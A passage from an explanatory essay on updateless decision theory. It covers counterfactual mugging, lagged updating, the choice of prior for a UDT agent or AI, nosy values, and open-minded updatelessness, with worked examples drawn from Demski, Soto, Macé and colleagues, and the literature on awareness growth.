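| UDT | $260,000 | $26,000,000 | $12,870,000 | $12,870,000 |

In expectation under the prior, the lag costs nothing with fresh coins and $12,820,500 with a single toss. In return, the agent never loses more than $1,000 on tails. Demski defended such a compromise when a commenter objected that an agent has to choose between updating and not updating. He said the agent could accept Omega's offer a finite number of times and so get some of the gains of updatelessness without sacrificing too much in any one branch. The commenter replied that this only spreads the choice over several decisions, since in any given week the agent still has to give up one benefit or the other. Both are right, because a lag limits the loss in each branch, but with a single toss every refusal from week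 11 onward still gives up an expected $4,950 under the prior.

The lag also lets an agent update on which world it is in without updating on how a recent coin toss landed, which neither ordinary UDT nor full updating can do. Suppose the agent whose odds in favor of Earth double every day uses its day-30 beliefs on day 100. On day 30 it was already nearly certain of being on Earth, so it ignores the lizards unless their reward runs into the trillions of dollars. If Omega tossed its coin on day 99, the day-30 beliefs still give heads a probability of one half, so the agent pays Omega.

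The agent manages this only because the evidence about Earth is old and the coin toss is recent. If Omega had announced tails 20 weeks before asking for the money, the agent would refuse, even if it still endorsed giving equal weight to both sides of the coin. An agent with a lag discards old reasons that came from its prior, whether they are good or bad.

An agent with the lag also does badly when a prize depends on a long series of payments. Suppose Omega asks for $100 a week for 100 weeks, and on heads pays $1 million only to an agent that would have made every payment. Paying throughout is worth $495,000 in advance. If the agent doesn't foresee that it will stop paying, it makes ten payments and never qualifies for the prize, so its behavior is worth −$500. If it does foresee this, it refuses from the start and gets nothing.

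Such an agent would also want to bind itself before the lag ends. In week 5 it knows that the coin landed tails, but it still decides by its beliefs from before the toss, and by those beliefs it should go on paying. It would sign a contract that forced it to pay every week if it could, provided Omega took such contracts into account. Eventual Learning requires it to sign, because signing is the best decision by the beliefs it must use that week. The lag therefore ends the payments only if the agent can't bind itself during the first ten weeks. This is an example of the complaint by the defender of UDT in Demski's dialogue that an updating agent has an incentive to make itself updateless.

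No single lag suits every problem. With fresh coins, a lag of one week would be enough, while a toss announced 20 weeks before the request requires a lag of more than 20 weeks. The lag can also grow over time. If f(t) is half of t, rounded down, the agent makes one payment on a toss revealed in week 1 and 101 payments on a toss revealed in week 101.

Demski met the same trade-off in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), which concerns facts that an agent could calculate. The agent uses beliefs from an early stage of its reasoning to choose a policy for using its later ones, and a function f sets how early that stage is. If f grows more slowly, the agent accepts more muggings, but it reaches reasonable policies later and has to take crazier possibilities seriously. Demski called the method a dirty trick and said that it gives no guidance on choosing f. In the comments, Richard Ngo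 suggested letting still earlier beliefs decide how to use the early ones. Soto replied that extra layers protect better against harmful information but also lead to sillier decisions at the earliest layer, so how fast f should grow is still an open question.

### Limiting the entanglements

The other way to make an updateless agent learn is to keep UDT and restrict its prior. If the prior rules out entanglement that lasts forever, the policies that are best at different stages can eventually agree, as Learning-UDT requires. Suppose that under an agent's prior, Omega's payments on heads can depend only on what the agent does on tails in the first ten weeks. If Omega asks for money in week 11, the agent expects paying to gain it nothing on heads, so it refuses. After tails, it behaves like the agent with the ten-week lag.

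The two agents stop paying for different reasons. The agent with the lag can believe that Omega's offer continues, but it no longer gives weight to heads. The agent with the restricted prior still gives heads a weight of one half, but it is certain that Omega won't reward any further payments in that case. That belief is false if Omega has described the game truthfully, and it would have cost the agent $10,000 a week from week 11 onward if the coin had landed heads. This is why Demski's imagined defender says that restricting the prior means advising people to be delusional, unless reality restricts entanglements too.

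The charge doesn't apply if the agent has grounds for expecting an entanglement to fade. Suppose it thinks that, on heads, Omega has a 10 percent chance of abandoning the scheme for good after each week, but that on tails the requests will continue. The expected gain from paying in week t is 0.5 × $10,000 × 0.9^(t − 1), and the expected cost is $50. The gain exceeds the cost only through week 44, so an ordinary UDT agent pays 44 times and stops. If the agent would endorse the 10 percent on reflection, it has a good reason to stop. It would need similar grounds for every entanglement that could otherwise last forever.

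Demski's defense of restricting entanglements is more modest. He compares the restriction to an assumption researchers make when they study how agents learn by trial and error, that the environment contains no traps, or mistakes the agent can never undo. Suppose one lever pays $1 a day, while an untried lever either pays $2 a day or kills whoever pulls it. An agent that fears the second lever enough will never pull it, and so will never find out whether it is safe. If any untried action might be deadly, no method of exploration can guarantee that the agent learns to do well. Researchers may need to assume there are no traps in order to study learning at all, even though the real world has them. Demski suggests that an entanglement that lasts forever likewise stops UDT from learning, so it may be worth studying how UDT learns when entanglements are bounded.

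A commenter on his post extended the comparison. An agent has to rely on its prior to be prudent about traps, and this keeps it from learning about every opportunity it might have had. The commenter argued that an agent similarly can't be perfectly updateless and also learn, because learning means eventually moving to something like updated beliefs, while updatelessness can mean letting a counterfactual world affect its choices forever.

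This defense treats bounded entanglement as an assumption for proving theorems, so no agent has to believe something false. But such a theorem wouldn't cover the case where the lizards might be real. Also, an agent that wrongly assumes there are no traps may be ruined in the world it is actually in, while one that wrongly assumes away a lasting entanglement after tails keeps its $100 a week, and the loss falls on the heads branch.

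Demski leaves open whether a prior can be rich enough for an agent to learn about many kinds of decision problem, including counterfactual muggings, while excluding the possibilities that stop UDT from learning. He thinks that Diffractor, the forum user he credits with the term "nosy neighbor", has made at least some progress on this. Soto described unpublished results by Diffractor in which updateless policies are not very hard to compute and earn good payoffs in the long run. The results assume that the environment doesn't contain too much information that is harmful to learn, which Soto likens to assuming there are not too many traps.

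## Can an agent distrust its own prior?

An agent that decides using ten-week-old beliefs eventually drops every old reason that came from its prior, good or bad. To drop only the bad ones, it would have to examine the prior and conclude that some of the prior's weights are mistaken. The imagined defender of UDT in Demski's dialogue thinks an agent can't do this. The defender holds that priors are subjective, and that an agent must trust its own because it is the most accurate description of reality the agent can give.

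### Why an agent's own beliefs look best to it

The defender cites a result about the practical value of beliefs from Levinstein's (2017) *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, which asks how much an agent should expect to lose by acting on one probability rather than another. In his example, Alice decides whether to take an umbrella. With it, she loses 1 unit of utility if it rains and 2 if it stays dry. Without it, she loses 4 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. If x is her probability of rain, her expected loss is 2 − x with the umbrella and 4x without it, so she takes it if x is above 2/5.

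Suppose x is 0.6. Alice's expected loss is then 1.4 if she takes the umbrella and 2.4 if she leaves it. If she let someone who put the probability of rain at 0.3 decide for her, that person would leave the umbrella, and by her own calculation her expected loss would be higher by 1. Someone who put the probability at 0.7 would take the umbrella, as she would, so letting that person decide would not increase her expected loss.

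Small differences in probability matter when Alice doesn't know which decisions she will face. Suppose a bet pays $2 if it rains, and its price will be a random amount between $0 and $2. If her probability of rain is 0.6, she should buy at any price up to $1.20. If she acted as though it were 0.7, she would also buy at prices between $1.20 and $1.40, which by her own calculation would cost her one cent on average. If her probability is x and she acts on y, she expects to lose (y − x)² dollars.

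A *scoring rule* is a penalty for a probability that depends on whether the claim turns out to be true. The bets above produce the Brier score, which is (1 − y)² for a claim that is true and y² for one that is false. An agent whose own probability is x expects a penalty of

x(1 − y)² + (1 − x)y²

for acting on y, and this is smallest when y = x. A scoring rule is *proper* if every agent expects its own probability to get the lowest penalty, and *strictly proper* if no other probability ties with it. Some natural rules aren't proper. If the penalty were simply the distance from the truth, an agent at 0.6 would expect a penalty of 0.48 for its own probability but only 0.40 for certainty.

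Levinstein uses a theorem by M. J. Schervish to show that if an agent maximizes expected utility and might face a bet at any odds, the penalties it expects from acting on its beliefs form a strictly proper scoring rule. The agent therefore expects to do worse by acting on any probability other than its own.

Levinstein assumes that neither the agent's actions nor its beliefs affect the events in question. Horowitz (2025), in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, gives an example in which beliefs do affect them. A friend is buying either a red salamander or a spotted one and likes you to be right. If you believe the pet will be red, the friend buys the red one, and likewise for spotted. If you have no opinion, the friend tosses a coin. At 50-50 you expect a Brier penalty of 0.25, but if you became certain of red you would expect no penalty. You therefore expect that other beliefs that you can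 state in full would be more accurate than your own. Horowitz still considers 50-50 the rational response.

Levinstein's argument doesn't directly cover counterfactual mugging, because Omega also responds to the agent, but the defender can draw a similar conclusion from the optimality proof. The ex ante optimal policy has the highest value under the agent's prior, so a policy that is best under some other prior can't have a higher value by that measure. For example, the agent that gives a 40 percent chance to No-mega, the being who rewards people for refusing Omega, would pay Omega if it acted on a prior with no chance of No-mega. By its present calculation, paying would cost it $4,000 − $2,970 = $1,030.

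The agent would reach the same figure if the 40 percent were an accident. Any prior passes this test when the agent scores it with that same prior, so passing is no evidence that the prior's weights are right.

### Better beliefs that the agent can't yet state

In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski objects that the argument compares the agent's beliefs only with alternatives it can fully specify. Alice can think Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers because he has more information, even if she doesn't know exactly what he believes. She can likewise expect her own later beliefs to be more accurate without knowing exactly what they will be.

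Levinstein agrees, and another of his examples shows how this works. Alice's favorite team has a 75 percent chance of winning if Jake pitches and a 25 percent chance if he doesn't. Alice thinks Jake is as likely to pitch as not, so she puts a win at 0.5 and expects a Brier penalty of 0.25. Suppose Bob has looked up who is pitching. His probability is then either 0.75 or 0.25, and Alice expects his penalty to be 0.1875. But if she adopted 0.75 without asking him, she would expect a penalty of 0.3125. She can therefore prefer Bob's beliefs to her own without preferring any particular number to 0.5.

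The defender identifies this kind of trust with the *reflection principle*, which Horowitz credits to a 1984 paper by Bas van Fraassen:

P_A(X | P_B(X) = y) = y.

Here P_A stands for Alice's probabilities, P_B for the probabilities she trusts (usually her own later ones), and X for any claim. Alice gives X a probability of y, conditional on her later self giving it a probability of y.

The defender doesn't think this gives Alice a reason to change her prior. If she trusts Bob and learns that he puts a win at 0.75, she also reaches 0.75 by ordinary conditioning. An updateless agent's prior already includes its trust in Bob, so it can treat his answer as one of its possible observations and adopt a policy such as "bet on the team if Bob says 0.75".

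This reply covers only changes of mind that count as evidence under the agent's prior. Suppose the agent reconsiders the 40 percent probability it gave No-mega and decides the figure was a mistake, though it has learned nothing new about the box. Conditioning produces this change only if the outcome of such reflection already counted as evidence about what is in the box under the prior.

The reflection principle also needs exceptions, because people forget things and make mistakes. Horowitz discusses a correction that R. A. Briggs proposed in 2009:

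P₀(X | P₁(X) = r) = r − D_r.

An agent that expects its later probability to differ from the one it would reach by conditioning should correct for the difference. If Alice expects a drug to make her overconfident by 0.2, she should treat a later probability of 0.9 as 0.7. By the same rule, an agent should discount a change of mind about No-mega that didn't come from conditioning, as if a drug had caused it. Horowitz argues that people can sometimes expect a departure from conditioning to be more accurate, because they may know something now that their later selves won't. An agent that revises its prior on reflection, by contrast, claims that its later self is the better judge.

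Demski raises a different difficulty, which he calls a size problem. Alice can consider every way her later beliefs might turn out only if those beliefs fit inside her present ones. This is easy when she only wants Bob's opinion about one game. But to choose a policy in advance for everything a larger mind might come to believe, she would need a model of that mind. If her later self will have twice her memory, she generally has no room for a complete description of it.

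The defender suggests that finite agents might have to update, because adopting new beliefs can take less computation than planning how to respond to every possible set of them. Demski accepts this as one view, but worries that it leaves UDT as the ideal that finite agents try to approximate. His next argument assumes that someone can build a working UDT agent, so limited computing power is no longer the reason for departing from the theory.

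### Two candidates for the human prior

Suppose people have discovered the objectively correct human utility function and know how to build an AI that follows UDT with any utility function. They only have to choose its prior. Demski asks the defender whether that prior should be very broad, like Solomonoff's.

The defender says people should give the AI exactly their own prior. A broader prior would make the AI sacrifice utility for worlds that people don't believe in, and one that included too much information might make it turn down trades that people would endorse. For example, an AI that started out certain the coin had landed tails would refuse to pay Omega.

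Demski replies that nobody knows exactly what the human prior is. The defender proposes that the AI estimate it by studying humans. Demski then asks whether the AI should be updateless about the human prior too. Suppose people have narrowed it down to two candidates, P₁ and P₂. They can't tell which one represents their beliefs better, but the AI will be able to. Suppose also that P₁ is correct, and that P₂ is so bad that an AI following UDT with even odds on the two would cause a catastrophe by the standards of P₁. The defender concedes that the AI should update on which candidate is correct.

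Demski thinks people, like this AI, are still working out which prior to use. The defender had assumed that people already endorse their prior and would keep it if they could redesign themselves. If people are still deciding, they have the same reason as the AI to update on the answer.

The defender then asks whether an agent may depart from UDT whenever it doesn't fully know its own beliefs. Demski isn't sure that this is the exact condition. For him, the doubt is about which beliefs to endorse. An agent could know its own probabilities exactly, including 40 percent for No-mega, and still wonder whether 40 percent is right.

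### Does ordinary UDT already handle this?

A reader, cousin_it, called the two-candidate case the post's central argument but did not see how it worked. He proposed a simpler case with two envelopes. One contains $100, and opening the other costs $10,000. A long computation will show which is which. If a UDT agent has time to finish the computation, it opens the right envelope. If not, it opens neither, because opening one at random would lose $4,950 on average. Ordinary UDT gets this right without changing its prior, because a policy can respond to the result of the computation.

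Demski answered with an example about learning what people value, which he later developed in *Geometric UDT*. People have narrowed their values down to puppies or rainbows, at even odds, and the AI will find out which within seconds of being switched on. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. Filling it with the one they don't value is worth nothing.

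The AI does best by making whatever people turn out to value, which is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95. Always making rainbows is worth only 50. This agrees with cousin_it's point, since a UDT agent behaves as if it had updated.

The result changes if both possibilities are nosy neighbors, like Lizard World, so that people who value one thing also care about what the AI would have made if they had valued the other. Demski suggests that someone who cares about what happens in the Game of Life, a mathematical system of cells that live and die by fixed rules, has nosy values if they care about the patterns in the abstract as well as those on their own screen. Suppose that people care about the other world as much as their own. A policy of always making rainbows gives them 100 in each world if they value rainbows and nothing if they value puppies, so it is worth 100 on average. Matching production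 to people's values is still worth 95, because they get what they value in only one of the two worlds.

| Policy | Expected value without nosiness | Expected value with full nosiness |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what people don't value | 0 | 95 |

With full nosiness, a UDT agent makes rainbows even after it learns that people value puppies. At these payoffs, this result requires strong nosiness. Suppose people count what happens in the other world at a fraction k of its full value. Always making rainbows is then worth 50 + 50k, and matching is still worth 95, so the agent ignores what it learns only if k is above 0.9. If puppies were worth 10 instead of 90, matching would be worth 55, and the agent would ignore what it learns for any k above 0.1.

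Nosiness seemed odd to cousin_it when he applied it to his own example, because it would mean that the left envelope contains $100 even in the world where the right one does. Demski replied that his argument doesn't require nosy hypotheses to make sense, because a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense that he thinks is hard to rule out without learning. It would even count against him if they always made sense, because someone could then accept the behavior he complains of as ordinary counterfactual mugging. He also thinks they can make sense, since a person who values paperclips might want paperclips to exist even in a world where that person would not have valued them.

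Demski says that the argument is similar for learning the correct prior. To see how, suppose that P₁ gives Lizard World no probability and P₂ gives it one half. The lizards offer $20,000 for refusing Omega on Earth, and Omega's offer is worth $4,950 there. The AI gives each candidate even odds and will find out which is correct. If the lizards look only at what the AI does after finding that P₂ is correct, its best policy is to pay Omega under P₁ and refuse under P₂. This is worth

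0.5 × $4,950 + 0.5 × 0.5 × $20,000 = $7,475.

But suppose the lizards pay only if the AI would refuse on Earth whichever candidate it finds correct. The same policy is then worth only $2,475, while always refusing is worth $5,000. The AI will therefore refuse even if it finds that P₁ is correct, so people give up a bet worth $4,950 for the sake of lizards that have zero probability under the human prior.

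### Is the AI making a mistake?

Giving nosy hypotheses zero probability would block this result. Demski rejects this for values because he thinks human values may well be nosy. A commenter on *Geometric UDT* suggested instructing the AI to fit its behavior to the values it observes locally, instead of trying to be right across all possible worlds. This would produce matching in the puppy example but also ignore any concern people have for other worlds.

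The commenter who favored always making rainbows denied that the AI makes a mistake. The commenter argued that if people care equally about both worlds whichever values they have, it doesn't matter which world they are in, so the AI should make whatever takes fewer resources to make. Demski agreed about people whose values really are split evenly, but not about people who have one true set of values and don't know which. The commenter replied that the two cases are the same if the hypotheses about people's values are fully nosy, since even odds between two such hypotheses still favor rainbows.

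Demski thought the disagreement was about whether an agent should always maximize its explicit estimate of expected utility. He preferred a policy that people can show serves their true values, and compared this to how a statistician assumes that a population has a true average and looks for a method that gives good results whatever that average is.

The figures for full nosiness don't fully support this preference. If people value puppies, matching gives them 90 and always making rainbows gives them nothing. If they value rainbows, matching gives them 100 and always making rainbows gives them 200. So matching is better than always making rainbows only if people value puppies. Matching guarantees at least 90, but so does making what people don't value, or filling half of each world with puppies and half with rainbows, so the guarantee doesn't depend on finding out what people value. The example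 therefore gives a better reason for protecting each hypothesis's share than for learning which hypothesis is correct. Demski's later proposal has the hypotheses bargain with one another.

The case for updating is stronger when one candidate prior is nonsense that the agent would reject on reflection. The 50-50 weighting in the lizard example represents uncertainty about which prior people endorse. If they endorse P₁, they have no reason of their own to reserve a share for P₂. But this conclusion depends on judging the AI's policy by P₁, and a defender of UDT would judge it by the mixture the AI started with.

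### What does it mean to trust a prior?

Readers can miss this difference because "trust" has at least three senses here. An agent might trust its prior because the probabilities match frequencies, because they are its own, or because it would endorse them after thinking about what a prior should be.

Suppose the box that may contain No-mega comes from a warehouse where one box in 100 contains No-mega. If an agent starts with a 40 percent probability that No-mega is in the box, that prior is its own but doesn't match the frequency. If the agent learned about the warehouse and thought its policy should follow such records, it wouldn't endorse the 40 percent either. Without a warehouse or any other relevant record, the agent couldn't check its prior against a frequency, but it could still reject the 40 percent on other grounds, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses.

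The defender of UDT uses the second sense. In this sense, an agent can't distrust its prior, because the prior is its own by definition. The optimality proof needs only this sense, because it measures every policy by the agent's own prior. The same is true of the theorems about self-modification. Demski and colleagues specify that their probabilities represent an agent's subjective beliefs and not objective facts. They use "trust" differently, to mean an agent's willingness to leave its later self unmodified, which is possible even if both act on a prior that the agent acquired by accident.

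Demski suspects that subjectivists sometimes rely on the first sense without noticing, though the defender denies doing this. Some people start by endorsing Solomonoff's prior as a way to learn and end up believing in a multiverse that contains every possible computation. They can then mistake the prior's weights for facts about how common each kind of world is, a view he calls "multiverse frequentism".

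Demski's view uses the third sense, with frequencies as a partial guide. When the defender remarks that this sounds like realism about probabilities, Demski agrees but compares it to the kind of moral realism that Yudkowsky defends, and says one could call it "subjectively objective". Roughly, the standard for a good prior comes from the agent's own considered norms, but the agent can be wrong about what those norms require. This would be the standard beyond accuracy that he thinks choosing a prior for UDT requires. A strict subjectivist can report that an agent gives heads a probability of one half, but has no further basis for saying that it should.

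Wei Dai isn't sure that priors are subjective, and he leaves open which sense is right. Like Demski, he thinks an agent may be wrong about its prior, but he leaves it to philosophy to find a reasonable one, while Demski wants a decision theory for agents that haven't found one yet. Open-minded updatelessness is the view that an agent may revise its prior and then choose updatelessly by the new one. Someone involved in first formulating it commented that the original idea already included revision by "philosophy", meaning reflection on the principles for setting priors, which could lead to an objective prior if there is one. The original idea also covered possibilities that the agent had not conceived of.

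### Can others exploit a change of prior?

Martín Soto found Demski's proposal thought-provoking but didn't think it escaped the usual problem with updating, which is that an agent can't tell in advance, for all situations, which updates are safe. What an agent believes, and which beliefs it endorses, are also facts about the world, and someone could punish the agent for responding to them.

The game of Chicken shows how this could happen. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its opponent will insist no matter what. With the payoffs used earlier, the agent should insist too, and its expected gain is 4. At 30 percent, it should yield. Now suppose that when this agent meets a determined opponent, it decides that its prior should have been 30 percent. An opponent who can predict this will insist, and the agent will yield and get nothing. The agent may regard this as correcting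 its prior, but the opponent benefits exactly as if the agent had updated on what it saw.

The lizards who require refusal under both candidates exploit the AI in a similar way. If the AI updates on which prior is correct, its policy is worth $2,475 under its starting mixture, when it could have had $5,000. Soto argues that an agent that promises to change its prior only after finding out which world it is in is not updateless, and loses the strategic advantages of not updating.

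Demski replied that, for the sake of clean results, he was comfortable assuming that nobody punishes this kind of update, as long as the resulting theory handles the possibility "somewhat sanely". This is stronger than the fairness assumption in the theorems about self-modification, which only excludes environments that treat agents differently when they behave alike. An agent that changes its prior may behave differently, and a fair environment can punish it for that.

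Soto saw no general solution, so he recommended studying which updates are safe given actual human priors and the environment people live in. He expected informal methods and repeated trials to work better than formal theory. Demski thought theory could still help people decide which AI designs to build. He agreed that theory depends on simplifying assumptions, but said researchers can make these more realistic over time and often keep the essential picture, as when general relativity preserved most of the practical predictions of Newton's theory of gravity.

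## What should an agent do on discovering a possibility its prior left out?

Halfway through a board game, a player may discover a rule they had never thought of and realize that a different opening would have been better. The player had never given that rule a probability. When someone first conceives of a possibility, philosophers call it *awareness growth*. Doubt about a prior is a different problem, because an agent that wonders whether 40 percent is too high a probability for No-mega has already thought of No-mega.

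### Unawareness and uncertainty

An agent that is unaware of a possibility, rather than uncertain about it, has given it no probability at all, not even zero. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, describe someone who doesn't know which film the local cinema is showing and has thought only of thrillers and comedies, and who therefore gives "thriller or comedy" a probability of one. Conditioning on evidence never lowers a probability of one, so it can't give a drama a positive probability.

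The optimality proof has the same limit, because it sums a policy's value over only the branches in the agent's prior. If the agent thinks of a new branch and gives it positive weight, a different policy may have the highest value. The proof holds for both the old sum and the new one, so the agent can't use it to choose between them.

An updateless agent also cannot prepare for each new possibility in advance. As Pettigrew points out in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, nobody can consider how they would respond to a particular new possibility without already having thought of it. By contrast, the agent can adopt a policy for responding to Bob's opinion because it can list the opinions Bob might have.

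In *Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2023), Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin described two ways an agent can remain updateless after such a discovery. A *closed-minded* agent ignores the new possibility and keeps to its plan. An *open-minded* agent asks which prior it should have had at the start, given everything it can now conceive of, and follows the policy that is best under that prior. They were worried that advanced AI systems might commit themselves early to get ahead of rivals, before thinking of everything that matters, such as a rival's idea of fairness.

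A closed-minded agent is dynamically consistent, but its plan may depend on a prior that leaves out something important. Sometimes it can't carry out the plan, for instance if the newly discovered rule forbids the move it planned. Macé and colleagues don't think this matters much, because the agent could be open-minded in just those cases, or do whatever comes closest to its plan.

### Alice and the crazy predictor

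Their main example is a game of Chicken with different payoffs from the one used earlier. A predictor dares or swerves first. Alice sees its move, then dares or swerves. She loses 10 if both dare and crash, 1 if the predictor dares and she swerves, and nothing if the predictor swerves and she dares.

A normal predictor foresees Alice's whole policy and plays the best reply to it. It swerves if she would dare even after seeing it dare, and it dares if she would swerve. Against it, a policy of always daring is therefore worth 0 to her, and swerving when it dares is worth −1.

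A crazy predictor dares no matter what Alice's policy is. This includes predictors who dare by mistake or because they wrongly expect her to swerve. Let c be the prior probability that the predictor is crazy. Always daring is worth −10c, because Alice crashes only if the predictor is crazy. Swerving when dared is worth −1 whether or not the predictor is crazy, so it is the better policy if c is above 1/10.

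| Alice's response to a dare | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Value if c = 0.05 | Value if c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 | −10 | −0.5 | −3 |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Now suppose that Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She plans always to dare and is certain that the predictor will swerve. Instead, the predictor dares, and it occurs to her that some predictors might dare no matter what. She could have explained the surprise in other ways, such as her senses deceiving her, but Macé and colleagues assume that crazy predictors are the only new possibility she thinks of.

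A closed-minded Alice dares anyway, as if the new idea had never occurred to her. An open-minded Alice asks what probability, c, she should have given to crazy predictors before the game began. If she divides probability equally among the types of opponent she can think of, c is one half. Daring is then worth −5, so she swerves. Macé and colleagues call this way of choosing c unrealistic. She might do better to consider how opponents come to be as they are, for instance whether evolution could have made some of them prefer crashing.

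An open-minded Alice still doesn't update on the dare. If she knows that a normal predictor would have foreseen her daring and swerved, the dare shows that daring now means a crash, so an updateful agent would swerve for any value of c. But if Alice decides that c should have been 0.05, she dares and accepts the crash, because in the more likely branches her policy makes a normal predictor swerve. She changes the initial weights of the branches and then chooses a policy by those weights, regardless of what she has since seen.

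Her new policy also has to fit what she has already done. By the post's definition, an open-minded agent chooses the best policy among those that agree with its past actions. For example, if Alice had thrown her steering wheel out of the window before she thought of crazy predictors, she could not adopt a policy of swerving.

### Daring in order to change Alice's mind

If open-minded Alice would set c at 0.3, a normal predictor can exploit her. It foresees that she will dare while she knows only of normal predictors, but that its dare will make her think of crazy ones and swerve. So it dares, and she loses 1. If she had been closed-minded, the same predictor would have swerved and she would have lost nothing.

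Macé and colleagues call an agent *exploitable* if some type of opponent does best by widening the agent's awareness and the agent's new best policy is worth less against that type than its old one was. Both calculations use the probabilities in the agent's new prior. Alice's old policy is worth 0 against a normal predictor and her new one is worth −1, so she is exploitable. The agent in Soto's objection to Demski would be exploitable in the same way, because it revises its prior whenever it meets a determined opponent.

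Alice can protect herself by being open-minded only where nobody can exploit it, so the post defines two versions of open-mindedness.

- *Ex ante optimal*: whenever its awareness grows, the agent adopts the prior it should have had at the start and follows the best available policy by that prior.
- *Unexploitable*: the agent does the same unless changing its policy would make it exploitable, in which case it accepts only policies that were acceptable before its awareness grew.

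In this game, no agent can have both properties if c is above 1/10. Once Alice has seen the dare and thought of crazy predictors, she must either dare or swerve. If her policy is to dare then, it is not the best policy by the prior she now endorses. If it is to swerve, a normal predictor can exploit her. The same conflict can arise wherever an opponent can reveal a possibility that changes the agent's mind in the opponent's favor, but only if the change hurts the agent against that opponent and is still worth making on average over all the branches.

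Macé and colleagues prefer the ex ante optimal version of Alice. Suppose c, the prior probability of a crazy predictor, is 0.3. Swerving loses Alice 1 against a normal predictor, an expected loss of 0.7, but gains her 9 against a crazy one, an expected gain of 2.7. If she endorses the 0.3, being exploited is worth it. The unexploitable Alice does not swerve. Any crazy predictor she meets will dare, which makes her think of crazy predictors, so she crashes into it while following a policy she already considers a mistake.

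Open-mindedness also leaves Alice no worse off than if she had known about both types from the beginning. With c at 0.3, a fully aware Alice would plan to swerve when dared, a normal predictor would dare, and she would lose 1. An opponent who widens Alice's awareness only gets her to consider something she would have wanted to know before making her plan.

A critic can reply that the same is true of people who give in to threats, and that they are still exploitable. The critic's case is stronger if opponents can choose to become crazy. A rational player might lock itself into daring before it knows anything about Alice in particular, because agents like her have a reputation for swerving. Suppose that 5 percent of opponents are crazy whatever agents like Alice do, and that another 25 percent lock themselves in if such agents are known to swerve. If they are, an open-minded Alice will put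 c at 0.3, calculate that daring is worth −3, and swerve. But if agents like her had a policy of always daring, c would be only 0.05 and that policy would be worth −0.5, which is better than the −1 she gets by swerving.

This reply shows that Alice's new prior has to account for how opponents come to be crazy, including any effect her own way of deciding has on them. It doesn't show that she should keep her old prior. *Open-Minded Updatelessness* treats c as fixed, so its calculation favors swerving more than it would if opponents could respond to her way of deciding.

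Alice also has to separate her beliefs about predictors in general from the dare that made her think of crazy ones. If the dare itself raises her estimate of c, she is partly updating, and a normal predictor can raise the estimate just by daring her. To set c as she should have at the start, she has to imagine knowing that crazy predictors are possible without having met anyone who behaves like one.

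### When would an open-minded agent close its mind?

According to Macé and colleagues, an agent that has been open-minded so far would want to fix its policy now and ignore later discoveries only for one or more of three reasons. Open-mindedness might take more computing power. The agent might expect future discoveries to lead it to beliefs or preferences that it doesn't now endorse. Or others might treat closed-minded agents better, for instance because a fixed policy is easier to simulate and therefore works better as a commitment. The last reason conflicts with the fairness assumption in the theorems about self-modification, under which policies with the same effective behavior have the same value.

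In the game of Chicken, Alice's decision depends on how sure she is that her list of opponents is complete. Suppose she has thought only of normal predictors and is certain there are no other kinds of opponent. If she realizes that a normal predictor might dare just to give her a new idea, she expects the idea to be false and to lower her payoff by 1, so she would rather commit beforehand to ignoring it. If she instead suspects that she has missed something, she has a reason to leave the decision to her better-informed later self.

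The strength of this reason is hard to work out, because Alice would need expectations about what she will believe after thinking of things she can't yet describe. Macé and colleagues say this requires more machinery than their framework contains, and leave it for future work.

### Keeping the old ratios

Open-minded updatelessness has no rule for choosing c. It assumes Alice already has a rule for setting priors, and the policy it recommends depends on whether that rule puts c above or below 1/10. Philosophers and economists have a separate literature on how probabilities should change when an agent becomes aware of new possibilities. Most of it is about what to believe rather than which policy to follow, but an agent could also use its rules to set a prior.

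The best-known rule is *reverse Bayesianism*, which the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013. If P gives the probabilities before awareness grows and P⁺ gives those afterwards, the rule requires that

P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

for any two incompatible possibilities A and B that the agent already had in mind. Suppose the person going to the cinema thought a German film twice as likely as a French one. After realizing that the film might be a drama, this person should still think German twice as likely as French.

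Even if this rule is correct, it doesn't help Alice. It fixes the ratios among the old possibilities but not how much probability the new one should get. She started with only one type of predictor, so there is no ratio to keep, and the rule allows any value of c.

Steele and Stefánsson argue that reverse Bayesianism is not a general requirement of rationality, because a new possibility can bear on the relative probabilities of the old ones. Suppose, to extend their cinema example, that a person starts with a 2/3 probability that the film is German and a 1/3 probability that it is French. The person then gives drama, the new possibility, a probability of 0.4 and, knowing that most dramas in circulation are French, divides this into 0.3 for French dramas and 0.1 for German ones. The remaining 0.6 keeps its old proportions, with 0.4 for German and 0.2 for French. German and French films now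 have a probability of 0.5 each, so the ratio has gone from 2:1 to 1:1, and the change is reasonable given what the person knows about dramas. On Steele and Stefánsson's account, an agent whose awareness grows replaces its old set of possibilities with a new one, and there is no general way to tell which of its old opinions this leaves unchanged.

### The other tenant and the other side of the coin

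*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani 2020) gives two examples which suggest that no formal restriction will fix the rule. In one, you are staying with Bob, a tenant who shares a flat with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give probability one half to the landlord and one half to Bob. Since Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, you also give probability one half to "a tenant is singing". Then you realize that there might be another tenant.

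If you keep all the old ratios, Bob must stay as likely as "a tenant", which leaves no probability for the other tenant. The natural response is to keep Bob and the landlord equally likely and let the probability of "a tenant" rise. For example, you might give 0.4 to the landlord, 0.4 to Bob and 0.2 to the other tenant.

In the other example, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You give heads and tails a probability of one half each. You think the tails side always shows a lion, so you also give one half to "the lion lands face up". Then you learn that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. The natural response is to keep heads and tails at one half each and move some of the lion's probability to Stonehenge.

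The two cases have the same logical form. In both, you begin with two equally likely possibilities and then discover that one of them can come about in a second way. Yet you should keep the ratio between the landlord and Bob in the flat case, and change the corresponding ratio between heads and the lion in the coin case.

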